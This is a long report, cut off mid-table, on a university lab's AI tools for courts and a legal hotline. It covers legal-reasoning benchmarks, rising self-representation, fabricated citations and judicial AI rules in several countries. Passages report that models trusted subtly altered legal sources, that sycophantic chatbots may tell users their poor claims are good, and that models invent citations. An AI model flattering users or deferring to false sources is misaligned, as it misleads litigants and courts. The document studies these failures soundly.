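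Training a model to follow the steps of a legal analysis seems to work better than asking it to. *Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses IRAC, the order law students learn for setting out an analysis (issue, rule, application, conclusion). A stronger model first wrote IRAC-style reasoning for a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to learn from. Further training then rewarded the small model for keeping to the structure. Its accuracy on bar exam questions rose from 47.9 to 58.1 per cent, and to 61.5 per cent when the researchers also supplied the correct legal passage. According to the paper, the gain came from the IRAC order itself, not from generic step-by-step reasoning.

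Ten points is a real improvement, but the trained model still got about four questions in ten wrong. Developers also have to repeat this kind of training for each new model, whereas they can reuse a reasoning flow.

### Does it close the gap, and would it help a frontier model too?

The best evidence on both points is *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and text, and used 128 of them for the final test. Each system had to determine the charge, the outcome and the sentence from the evidence and the candidate statutes, without seeing the court's decision.

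They also built JusticeAgent, a program that puts a fixed structure around a model. It lists the elements of the offence, assigns an agent (a separate run of the model with access to tools) to establish each one from the evidence, and allows the final judgment to rely only on facts established in this way. JusticeAgent also supplies "skills", which are lessons that the program has drawn from earlier cases and checked. These figures show how often each model found the exact charge:

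| Model | Alone | With JusticeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 32.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 47.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (commercial) | 78.1% | 93.8% |

The added structure greatly improved the small models' results. Qwen with the structure matched Claude Sonnet 5 without it, which is the kind of result Queen's Law describes. Qwen did not match GPT-5.6, the best commercial model in the test, which found the right charge in 89.1 per cent of cases without any added structure.

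Claude improved too, by about 16 percentage points. Qwen, the small model, gained 31, partly because it had more room to improve. But the structure eliminated a larger share of Claude's wrong charges, about 72 per cent compared with about 60 per cent of Qwen's. When both models used the structure, Claude's lead shrank from 30 points to 15. A court choosing purely on accuracy would therefore choose the larger model to run its reasoning flow.

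Some features of the study limit how far its results apply to OpenJustice. With 128 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly five to nine points. Replacing the recordings with written descriptions lowered JusticeAgent's average score by 24 points, more than twice the effect of removing any single piece of the legal structure, so some of the gain probably came from better handling of audio. Although the structure follows the law closely, the program generates it from the statutes and its own experience, and nobody has run the same test with steps that a judge wrote.

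The study also suggests that prompting alone is not enough. When the researchers asked Qwen to reason in a syllogism, from the legal rule through the facts to the conclusion, its accuracy rose only to 56.3 per cent.

In a test on German law, an open model working alone also scored well below the leading models. *BenGER* (2026) found that the built-in reasoning mode of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, added only 3.5 points on one set of tasks, where the gap was about 28. A model's own reasoning differs from an expert's steps, but the result shows that more reasoning doesn't automatically close a gap that large.

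Small models can outperform larger ones when the task is narrow and they have had legal training. In a 2026 study of extracting specified information from contracts, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues found that a legal model running on their own system beat five frontier models at 78 to 97 per cent lower cost. Of the results here, this comes closest to the lab's full claim, which includes price. On open-ended Chinese legal tasks, *LexRubric* (2026) found that frontier models beat most legal models, but that LegalOne-8B, a legal model with 8 billion parameters, beat several general ones. A survey, *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), reports that legally trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters can match general models four or five times their size. Those general models would have at most 70 billion parameters, while the largest open models have several hundred billion. All of these legal models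 owe their results to training, so they support the claim about small models better than the claim about expert-written steps.

Structure can even make a strong model perform worse. In some of the OpenExempt tests, the researchers gave models the correct answers to earlier steps and asked them only to finish the problem. This usually helped. But when the models had to calculate how much property would remain unprotected, four of the six reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) did worse with this help. The effect was largest in the strongest ones, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Servantez and colleagues suspect that such models learn to solve a problem from beginning to end and struggle when they start in the middle.

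Detailed steps in a reasoning flow might therefore hold back a frontier model, even if they help a weak one. For the same benchmark, Servantez and colleagues encoded the statutes as rules, and ordinary code then found the best exemption plan every time. A flow could leave that calculation to such a program and use the model only to read the facts and classify the possessions. A small model would benefit most, although classification is hard for it too. In the advanced set, Gemma 3 scored 0.33 on matching possessions to exemptions, compared with 0.55 for GPT-5.

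### Models that trust false sources

In a courtroom, a model will receive documents from people who want a particular result. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) measured how models react to false legal sources. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, such as by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with documents the researchers had subtly altered, for example by changing a date or the scope of an exception. The researchers told the models in the prompt that they could disregard a source that seemed misleading.

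Correct documents raised the score of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B from 62.6 to 92.5 per cent, while altered ones reduced it to 13.4 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, similarly rose from 70.5 to 97.5 per cent and fell to 14.0 per cent. The altered documents often changed the models' answers from right to wrong.

Molfetta and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that larger models are worse at resisting false authority. No model of any size resisted it reliably. Llama 3.1 8B did best, at 31.8 per cent, but it also made the least use of correct documents. The other six models scored between 13 and 21 per cent, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 did slightly better than the 4-billion one.

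Telling models to be more sceptical would not solve this, since a model that relied on its memory over the documents would also reject many correct ones. A reasoning flow can help by controlling where the documents come from. If the flow fetches each statute from an official database, the model does not have to take the rule from a party's brief, which may misquote it. The flow could also compare the brief's quotation with the official text and alert the judge to any difference. The program around the model provides this protection, so a small model could have it too.

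### The case for running a model locally

A court could reasonably choose a weaker model, most obviously to keep its files confidential. Those files contain medical records, children's names and sealed evidence. If the court uses a commercial service, it has to send them to the supplier's machines and rely on a contract for what happens to them there. Running an open-weight model on its own servers avoids this, but the court then has to secure those servers itself, which takes staff that a small court may not have.

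Courts have reason to be independent of even an entirely trustworthy supplier, because it can change a model, raise its price or withdraw it. Bhambhoria and colleagues cite a study in which an AI system's accuracy on basic mathematics problems fell from 98 to 2 per cent within months, and Vaddi warns that suppliers may update models without notice. A court that has tested one version needs to know that it is still using that version. If a party appeals, the court may also want to run the same model on the same file again. Downloading the model's weights lets the court do both, but it still relies on companies such as Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI to release better open models.

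Open models can save less money than their prices suggest. They usually cost less per token, the small piece of text by which suppliers bill. But Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, points out that the bill also depends on how many tokens a task uses, and structured reasoning uses many. *Analytica* (2026) tests a structured method outside law. The method raised the accuracy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-v3.1 from 61.0 to 64.3 per cent, but it also raised the cost per thousand questions from $3 to $59. With the same method, a 20-billion-parameter model performed about as well as DeepSeek did alone.

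In Vaddi's experiments, the best open model, Qwen3-A3B, was almost as accurate on average as GPT-4o-mini (46.5 against 47.2 per cent), but it cost more to run ($9.56 against $5.84 for the same set of experiments). Neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude 3.5 Haiku was a frontier model, so the study cannot show how open models compare with the largest systems.

Vaddi also rented the open models from a cloud company, which spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. A court with its own server pays for it even when it sits idle at night and on weekends. Qwen3-A3B uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, which makes it fast, but all 30 billion normally have to fit in the machine's memory. The lab proposes a Canadian computing system that many courts and clinics would share, which would lower the cost for each of them. Confidential files would again leave the courthouse, although they would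 stay in Canada.

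## The Pro Bono Ontario housing tool and the rise in litigants without lawyers

The case for the court project starts with the many people who face legal problems without help, and the courts that have to deal with the consequences. The lab's closest field test of its method is a tool for Pro Bono Ontario, whose lawyers give free advice through a telephone hotline. The need for help is real, but the project's figures overstate how much of it a legal tool could meet.

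### Where the figures come from

In its account of the court project, the law faculty says that nearly five billion people worldwide lack adequate legal help. The figure probably comes from the World Justice Project, an organisation that measures access to justice. *The Global Justice Gap*, by the same organisation, describes a gap affecting most of the world's population, but this total combines several kinds of injustice that vary in severity and often overlap. An estimated 1.4 billion people have unmet civil or administrative justice needs, the category closest to a lack of legal help.

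The Canadian figure of 78 per cent matches a calculation in National Magazine's *Are 80% of legal problems in Canada really going unmet?*, which uses a 2021 survey by Statistics Canada. Among people who said how they had handled a serious legal problem, 29 per cent contacted a lawyer, and in 24 per cent of those cases the lawyer did not help. That leaves 78 per cent without a lawyer's help. The magazine calls this an overly simplistic way to measure need, because many problems don't require a lawyer.

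*Experiences of serious problems or disputes in the Canadian provinces, 2021* (Savage and McDonald, 2022) explains that the survey also counts any problem with a possible legal solution as a legal problem, including vandalism, harassment and poor medical treatment. About 5.5 million people had a serious problem of this kind in the three years before the survey. Of those who stayed outside the formal justice system, 51 per cent got advice from friends or relatives and 21 per cent contacted a government department. It is therefore wrong to say that 78 per cent got no help.

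The faculty's story on the hotline project also wrongly says that 78 per cent could not afford a lawyer. Among people who took action without contacting a lawyer, 37 per cent said they could not afford legal help, while 41 per cent thought it would not be useful. Those who said they could not afford it were roughly a fifth of everyone with a serious problem. Queen's Law also equates the 78 per cent with nearly six million people, more than the survey's total for everyone with a serious problem. A fifth of that total is still about 1.1 million people, far more than a hotline with close to 30,000 calls a year could serve.

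### What AI has done to self-representation

In American federal courts, the share of non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11 per cent for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8 per cent in fiscal 2025. AI is an obvious possible cause, but ChatGPT became available everywhere at once in November 2022, so researchers have no courts without it for comparison.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares changes in self-representation in ordinary civil cases with changes in prisoners' petitions within each of 89 federal districts. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new filing fee or a pandemic backlog, cancels out. By fiscal 2025, self-representation in ordinary civil cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions. The gap had already been narrowing slowly before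 ChatGPT was released, and correcting for that trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points.

The number of self-represented non-prisoner cases in these districts rose by 86 per cent between fiscal 2022 and 2025, from 22,234 to 41,377. Other non-prisoner cases rose by 21 per cent. Between fiscal 2019, before the pandemic, and fiscal 2025, self-represented cases rose by 62 per cent and the others fell by 3 per cent.

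Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group because about nine in ten of their petitions already had no lawyer, which left that share little room to rise. The share outside prison rose by only 5.2 points, so the rest of the 6.6 points comes from a fall in the prisoners' share. The method also can't rule out other causes that affect only people outside prison. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, do not identify the exact cause.

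*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer before and after ChatGPT's release, using about 2.8 million non-prisoner court cases from fiscal 2008 to 2025. The share averaged 11.3 per cent before the release and 16.9 per cent after it. Cohen-Sasson also extended the earlier trend forward and tested whether the later figures departed from it. There was no clear jump at the release, but the share then began to climb by about 0.7 percentage points more per quarter than before. A tool that spread gradually would produce this pattern, but so would any other cause that built up after 2022.

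To measure AI use more directly, Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) by self-represented plaintiffs. A score flagged texts with unusually even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and many words typical of AI writing. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase over the earlier rate. The flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and 4.3 points among those on standard court forms. Forms leave less room for AI prose, so the increase there should be smaller if the score is detecting AI.

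The flagged complaints contained more legal citations but did no better in court. Among freely written complaints in cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged ones and 53.6 per cent of the others. In cases with a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent of the flagged ones and 8.4 per cent of the others, but there were only 47 such flagged cases, so 6.4 per cent is about three wins. Many recent cases are still pending.

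The two groups contain different people, so these results don't show that AI harms a plaintiff's chances. First-time filers accounted for 79 per cent of the flagged complaints and 70 per cent of the others. People who would not have sued without a chatbot may have weaker cases. Cohen-Sasson suggests that sycophantic chatbots could add to this by agreeing with users that their poor claims are good.

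A third study, Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), ran an AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints and found that the share with AI-generated text rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the detector's accuracy did not include legal writing. However, Shah and Levy also ran the detector on 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, and it wrongly flagged only one. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the rise, although the detector may have missed AI text that people had edited.

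The Georgetown critique also offers two other explanations for the growth in self-representation: household debt and federal agencies' retreat from enforcement in 2025. Hard times have had some effect before. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, self-represented filings rose by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013. But debt doesn't explain the recent rise well. People who fall behind on payments usually get sued, yet Shah and Levy found that cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly while those with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled.

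The enforcement explanation is harder to rule out. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the relative increase rose from 1.5 points in fiscal 2024 to 6.6 in fiscal 2025. If federal agencies stopped bringing civil rights and consumer cases that year, more people outside prison would have had to sue for themselves, and the comparison with prisoners would not remove that effect. AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise, but none of these studies can show how much.

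Whatever the cause, courts have more to process. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing, during the first 180 days of self-represented cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of entries per court was 158 per cent above its average before AI. There were more cases, and each generated about 38 per cent more entries.

### Cleaner filings that take more checking

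Canadian judges describe a similar change, but there is little data to test their impression. *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reports that filings have become cleaner and more voluminous, and that judges have to do more to verify them. Many cases could be affected, since at least one party had no lawyer at some point in 65 per cent of family cases active in 2024 and 2025. Self-represented people also filed 37 per cent of the requests for permission to appeal that the Supreme Court of Canada received in 2025.

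Much of the checking is for invented citations. Mach notes that most published decisions about fake AI citations or arguments involve self-represented people. In the United States, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. It also tested eight successive versions of ChatGPT's default model on the same 92 drafting requests. About 25 per cent of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.2 per cent from a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent from GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

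Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI could do the checking. Their benchmark has 1,300 short legal texts, many with planted errors such as a non-existent case, a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misstated ruling. OpenAI's GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged contained errors. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, did best overall. It found only 62.8 per cent of the errors, but 76.1 per cent of its flags were correct. Both companies have since released newer models.

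The share of false alarms could be higher in a court than in these figures, because the researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts they took from real briefs, while most citations in ordinary filings are presumably sound. A clerk would then spend much of the time checking flagged citations that were correct.

Canada has an advantage here because its case law is easier to search. In the American test, 132 correct citations were missing from the free database that the systems used. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash two-thirds. Canada's free database, CanLII, is generally complete for court judgments since 2001, and Ontario's human rights tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes much more work, and Liu and colleagues consider citing a real case that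 doesn't support the argument the kind of error most likely to distort an outcome.

### What the hotline tool does

The Pro Bono Ontario project tries to help people before they have to write a court filing on their own. The Law Foundation of Ontario gave $467,000 for a two-year pilot by the Conflict Analytics Lab and the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. The pilot covers housing law, including evictions and rent disputes. Queen's Law reports that a related project with a federal research grant will also test OpenJustice's conversation flows on employment problems.

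At intake, the tool collects structured information about the caller's problem. During the call, speech-to-text software transcribes the conversation, and the tool suggests relevant precedents and other information to the lawyer. It is also supposed to produce first drafts of legal documents.

Suppose the tenant with the flooding problem, whose lease ends on 30 April, calls the hotline. The intake tool could record the basic facts and, when the tenant mentions the notice date in the lease, alert the lawyer to the earlier legal deadline. The lawyer would check that that deadline applies, ask about anything missing and decide what to advise.

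Lawyers write the tool's legal steps in plain English before it goes into use, and the lawyer on the call can reject any suggestion. But the faculty also lists triage and answers to common legal questions among the tasks to automate, and it doesn't say whether a lawyer reviews the results first. This matters most for triage, because if the system wrongly marks an eviction as less urgent, the tenant could miss a deadline before speaking to a lawyer.

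Transcription can also introduce mistakes. If the software transcribes "thirtieth" as "thirteenth", applying the correct legal rule will produce the wrong deadline. A lawyer who is listening may notice the error, but could miss it while reading suggestions on a screen as a distressed caller talks. CoDial, the lab's research system, already had trouble extracting facts from typed conversations about bookings, and a housing call will usually be messier.

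### Why the trial matters

The Harvard lab will lead an evaluation that includes randomised controlled trials. In the simplest version, a computer would randomly assign each housing call to a lawyer with or without the tool. With enough calls, the two groups of callers would have similar problems, incomes and chances of success, so a clear difference in results would be due to the tool. Cohen-Sasson could not make that comparison because plaintiffs chose whether to use AI.

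A benchmark scores only the system's answer to a fixed question, but the effect of the hotline tool also depends on what the lawyer does with the answer. A lawyer may ignore a good suggestion, accept a bad one or, while reading the screen, miss something the caller says. The tool could make the service worse by distracting lawyers, even if its answers were accurate. It could also help despite being less accurate if it reliably reminded lawyers to ask about deadlines.

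According to Queen's Law, the evaluation will measure whether lawyers work faster without giving worse advice. It will also compare the accuracy of OpenJustice's output with that of human advice and examine whether the tool works equally well for different groups of people. Those groups should include callers with different accents, since the tool depends on speech recognition. The related project will compare custom tools with general-purpose AI such as GPT, which could help show whether the lawyers' written steps improve the results.

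Faster calls with no loss of quality would count as success on these terms. If a call takes 30 minutes and the tool saves five, the same lawyers can handle a fifth more calls, which would be a real benefit for an overstretched service. But the published plan has no target for time saved, no limit on acceptable errors, and no mention of tracking what happens to the tenants afterwards. Dahan presents the project as a way to prevent homelessness, so the most convincing measure would be whether callers kept their homes.

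If 70 per cent of tenants normally kept their homes, such a trial would need about 1,250 tenants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 75 per cent. The hotline may have enough housing calls for that, but somebody would have to contact the tenants months later. A change in the length of calls would be much easier to detect.

The researchers also have to decide whether to randomise calls or lawyers. If each lawyer takes some calls with the tool and some without, the lawyer may learn useful questions from it and ask them on every call, which would hide part of the benefit. Assigning each lawyer to one group avoids this, but with only a few lawyers, differences in how fast they work could look like an effect of the tool.

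As of early December 2026, neither lab appears to have published results from the pilot. Queen's Law says "early benchmarking" suggests better accuracy and stability than standard language models, but gives no figures.

### Does a lawyer in charge solve the problem?

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks are a poor measure of how well a model will help people without lawyers. A typical test question has the relevant facts in order and the irrelevant ones removed, work a lawyer would normally do. Someone without legal training may bury the important fact in a long story, leave it out, or start from a mistaken belief about the law.

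Lou and Shin's own experiment is weak evidence for this. They added typing errors or descriptions of scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions and gave them to three small, older OpenAI models. Accuracy generally fell, but few real users make a typing error every two to four words, and they do not claim firm conclusions. Missing facts are probably a more serious problem. Lou and Shin cite research in which models filled in unstated requirements with their own assumptions 41 per cent of the time.

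Pro Bono Ontario's tool is for lawyers, and Lou and Shin accept that current benchmarks may be a reasonable guide when a lawyer uses a model on a client's behalf. A hotline lawyer can protect the final advice by asking for a missing fact or rejecting a bad suggestion. This is a much weaker safeguard for the information that goes into the system, because the intake tool and the live transcript both use the caller's own account. The lab should therefore test the tool on real or realistic calls, including ones in which the caller leaves out the fact that decides the case.

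The same difficulty will be greater in court. A judge's drafting tool would have to work from filings by people who never had a lawyer, and some of those filings will contain a chatbot's mistakes. The judge also has less freedom than a hotline lawyer to fix the problem, because helping one party build a case may seem unfair to the other.

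## What the partner courts do with AI, and the rules for judges

Both partner courts already use AI, but mainly for sorting, searching and transcription. The Cour de cassation in Paris sees drafting tools as promising but difficult. The Hong Kong Judiciary advises judges not to use generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) for legal analysis until the technology meets certain conditions. Courts elsewhere also insist that a judge make the decision, but their rules differ on how much of the preparatory work a machine may do.

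### The Cour de cassation's own tools

The Cour de cassation reviews whether a lower court applied the law correctly, without retrying the case, and then either rejects the appeal or quashes the decision. In an April 2025 report on its use of AI, the court says its in-house data science team gives it a unique position in the French judiciary (Cour de cassation, 2025).

Since 2019, the court has used one of the team's AI tools to remove identifying details from judgments so that it can publish them as open data. Since 2020, another has helped send each civil appeal to the right chamber, based on the lawyers' written arguments. The court says this has considerably improved how it organises the work. A wrong suggestion presumably does little harm, since one chamber can pass a case to another.

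A more ambitious project, Divergences, is meant to help find conflicting rulings. The court reports "interesting" results in finding similar decisions, summarising them and tagging them with keywords. These steps are useful, but similar decisions do not necessarily conflict, and the 2025 report still describes help with finding divergences as a possible future function. The Canadian project plans to detect doctrinal drift, an area where a well-placed court team has made only partial progress.

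For the report, a working group asked all the court's judges and its registry staff what they needed, then assessed each proposed use. It found quick gains in simple tasks such as spotting the statutes and cases cited in a document. It also thought finding precedents and linking related appeals justified a larger investment. Many requests needed ordinary case-management software more than AI.

The group saw strong potential in drafting tools, especially for series of near-identical cases, but also major ethical, legal and technical difficulties. It found that the court does not need AI to help judges decide, partly because its judges are already highly specialised. The group's central rule is that a human must remain involved at every stage, from analysing the file to writing the decision. AI may help occasionally, but only at the judge's request and under the judge's control.

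The group also recommended an ethics charter, and the court adopted one in October 2026. The Cour de cassation's *IA : la Cour se dote d’une charte éthique* (2026) says the charter goes beyond what regulation requires to protect the particular role of a cassation judge.

The court prefers to build its own tools, which could make it a demanding partner. It found in-house development much cheaper than hiring contractors and better for controlling data. It also wants to run AI on its own servers or on a secure cloud governed by European Union law. OpenJustice's open code and support for open-weight models would suit that policy, but the shared Canadian computing system the lab hopes to build would not, at least for confidential French files.

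### Why French cassation rulings suit machine analysis

French cassation rulings have an unusually regular structure. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) used this structure in *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* to build a dataset from the court's public database. The dataset covers 86,464 rulings by the five civil chambers between 2016 and 2025. It contains 121,536 pairs, each with a ground of appeal (a distinct legal complaint about the lower court's decision) and the court's answer.

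Suppose an employer loses a dismissal case and appeals to the Cour de cassation, arguing first that the court of appeal misread a clear clause in the contract, and second that it misapplied an article of the Labour Code. The ruling sets out each ground and answers it separately. If the second ground succeeds, the answer usually opens by citing the article, then explains the error and concludes that the court of appeal "violated the above-cited text". The Cour de cassation can then quash only the affected part of the decision. Of the rulings that quashed at least part of a decision, 38.8 per cent also rejected a ground.

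The standard phrases indicate why a ground succeeded. French legal scholars sort the reasons into a few categories, two of which account for 80 per cent of successful grounds. A violation of the law means that the lower court misapplied or misinterpreted a legal text. A lack of legal basis means that the court's factual findings were too incomplete to check whether it applied the law correctly.

Because the wording is so regular, the researchers could sort the answers with ordinary code. They wrote 149 search patterns for successful grounds and 110 for rejected ones. Two annotators with legal training then read 400 grounds without seeing the program's labels. The program matched their agreed labels for about 91 per cent of the grounds. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model given the annotators' instructions, scored three to four points lower. That gap is small for a test of this size, but the code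 also lets a lawyer see which phrase produced each label.

These results support leaving the most predictable parts of legal work to fixed rules. They are much weaker evidence that AI could draft the reasons, because the program reads an answer the judges have already written, which a drafting tool would not have.

The published rulings also leave out much of the court's reasoning. In a summary rejection, the court says only that a ground cannot succeed. Such rejections rose from 46.4 per cent of all rejected grounds in 2016 to 73.1 per cent in 2024. This fits Dahan's argument that databases of judgments miss much of what judges know. If judges at the Cour de cassation wrote down how they recognise a hopeless ground, they would record knowledge that no model could learn from these rulings.

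A trial court would be much harder to model than the Cour de cassation, which does not re-examine evidence and hears appeals drafted by a specialised bar of 132 lawyers. A Canadian trial judge may have to choose between the conflicting accounts of two people without lawyers, neither of whom has stated a legal ground.

### What Hong Kong permits

The Hong Kong Judiciary issued guidelines on generative AI for judges and support staff in July 2024. Their first guiding principle is "No delegation of judicial functions" (Leung, 2024, *The Hong Kong Judiciary Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). The uses the Judiciary considers suitable include summarising information, translating legal texts, and writing speeches, emails and letters, according to its paper for the city's legislature, *Latest Developments of the Judiciary’s Use of Technology in Court Operations* (2025).

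The Judiciary does not recommend generative AI for legal analysis, including judgment writing, until a model has a "proven ability" to protect confidential information and adequate built-in checks to ensure accuracy and reliability. Running OpenJustice locally could help with confidentiality, and reasoning flows could help with accuracy and reliability, but the lab has not published the accuracy figures that would count as proof.

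The Judicial Institute, the Judiciary's training and research body, has tested generative AI since 2023. As of May 2025, the institute still had extensive concerns about using AI for legal research, legal analysis or judgment writing, even as an assistant. The main ones were accuracy, consistency and the transparency of the reasoning. Models have improved considerably since then, so the tests need repeating. Because the institute already runs such tests, it would be a natural place to evaluate the project's tools.

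Hong Kong's most advanced judicial use of AI is speech-to-text. The Judiciary trained its system for more than ten months on court recordings and legislation, which raised its accuracy from about 60 to about 80 per cent. Judges have used it for real-time notes since December 2023. By May 2025 it was available in 46 courtrooms, and the Judiciary planned to start a pilot that November using it to help produce official transcripts.

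Accuracy of 80 per cent may be good enough for notes, because the judge has heard the witness and can correct them, but it would be much too low for a drafting tool that took its facts from the transcript. If the figure refers to words, the system gets about one in five wrong, and a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer.

The city's courts have also had a serious dispute about copied text in judgments, although it did not involve AI. In the Hong Kong Judiciary's *Statement by Chief Justice of Court of Final Appeal* (2026), issued on 27 July, Chief Justice Andrew Cheung announced that High Court judge Wilson Chan would retire early over repeated "judicial copying". The term usually means reproducing long passages from one side's submissions in a judgment. Some of the resulting appeals had led to retrials. Cheung said that copying raises serious concerns about whether a judge has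 brought an independent mind to the case.

A template that already contains the legal analysis could raise the same concern. Standard phrases are normal in Paris rulings and help lawyers understand them, but in Hong Kong, two judgments with the same paragraphs of analysis could suggest that the judge had not thought about the second case. The tool would need to let the judge apply the law to the facts and make it clear that the judge had done so. It would probably also need to record the judge's changes.

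MLex's *Hong Kong's judiciary to consult legal profession on AI guidelines* (2026) reported in April that the Judiciary was drafting separate guidelines for lawyers and court users, and would continue to explore AI for judicial and non-judicial work.

### Rules for judges in Canada

No Canadian court is among the project's named partners, although Thomas Cromwell is a former Supreme Court judge. Any Canadian court that joined would bring its own rules.

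The Federal Court, which hears immigration, intellectual property and other federal cases, adopted interim principles on AI in December 2023. It promised not to use AI, and specifically automated decision-making tools, in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. The promise covers how the Court decides the issues, as set out in its written reasons. A program that only corrected a judge's spelling should fall outside the promise, but one that supplied the legal analysis would come very close to being covered.

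The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published guidelines in September 2024 that allow judges to use AI for support but not to delegate their decision-making authority to it. The council also calls for strong information security, understandable explanations of a tool's output, and regular monitoring of the tool's effects. A readable reasoning flow could help with the explanations. Monitoring would take more work, because the court would have to compare decisions made with and without the tool.

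Quebec's courts are particularly cautious about AI. In August 2026, the Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts issued common guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines are recommendations, but they are strictly worded. Judges may not delegate their decision-making function "in whole or in part", and generative AI can never replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation. The courts add that they do not yet have their own authorised, secure tools, and that the guidelines do not encourage judges to adopt AI.

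The Quebec courts also argue that the opacity of AI systems alone justifies caution. A reasoning flow only partly addresses this concern, because the language model inside it remains opaque. The courts' objection to replacing human deliberation would apply even to a fully transparent program.

*The Use of AI in Canadian Courts* argues more broadly against AI help with judicial decisions, because people tend to defer to a computer's recommendation and few judges could tell how a complex system had reached it. It suggests that courts may gain more from additional judges and staff. That is a fair challenge to a project meant to relieve overloaded courts, although this grant would pay for very few extra staff.

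Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) reported in June that other Canadian courts were still developing new AI policies and issuing guidance on good practice.

### Rules for courts in Europe

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, works on AI in courts through CEPEJ, its commission on the efficiency of justice. CEPEJ adopted an ethical charter in December 2018 based on respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and human control of decisions. In 2025, the Cour de cassation's working group considered the charter still fully relevant despite technical changes. CEPEJ's advisory board on AI has also prepared a paper for a consultation with the French court, so two of the project's listed partners had worked together before.

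The Council of Europe's draft guidelines on generative AI in courts apply similar ideas to newer systems. Only courts may exercise judicial authority, people must have effective access to a human judge, and AI output is never binding. Courts should also deploy the tools under public control. Open source code would make that easier, but somebody at the court would still have to decide when to update the model or switch it off.

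Individual courts have added their own charters. The Conseil d’État's *Charte d’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle au sein de la juridiction administrative*, from December 2025, applies to everyone in France's administrative courts, from judges to interns. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Charte d’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle* followed in January 2026. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports that Ireland's guidelines for judges caution against relying on AI for legal analysis. England and Wales will allow AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decision-making, Scottish Legal News' *England* reported in October 2026.

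The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and design them for human oversight. Courts that use these systems also have duties, including assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

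Purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments or handling communication between staff, falls outside the class. The Act also exempts some systems that would otherwise qualify, if they neither pose a significant risk nor materially influence a decision's outcome, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, or do preparatory work. Another exemption covers systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided they do not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. This exemption could apply to the project's drift-detection tool.

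The Cour de cassation's working group described the exceptions as numerous and fairly broad, and expected most court uses to fall outside the high-risk category. This is plausible for the uses it listed, which are mostly sorting and searching, but much less so for a drafting tool with built-in legal analysis, because the high-risk category covers applying the law to the facts.

Releasing the code as open source would not exempt a high-risk system from the Act. The Act exempts research and development before a system's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. The team could therefore experiment more freely on closed files than on live cases.

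The Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The project runs until about 2031, so a tool ready for wider use when it ends would have to comply whichever date applies.

French law also bans profiling individual judges, so Floro and colleagues report their statistics only by chamber. A drift-detection tool in France could compare courts or chambers, but could not rank judges by how often they depart from a precedent.

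### What the rules would mean for the drafting tools

The project's drafting tools could perform several functions, and courts would have to assess each one separately. The table gives the most likely position for each function, based on the rules above:

| Function | France | Hong Kong | Federal Court of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
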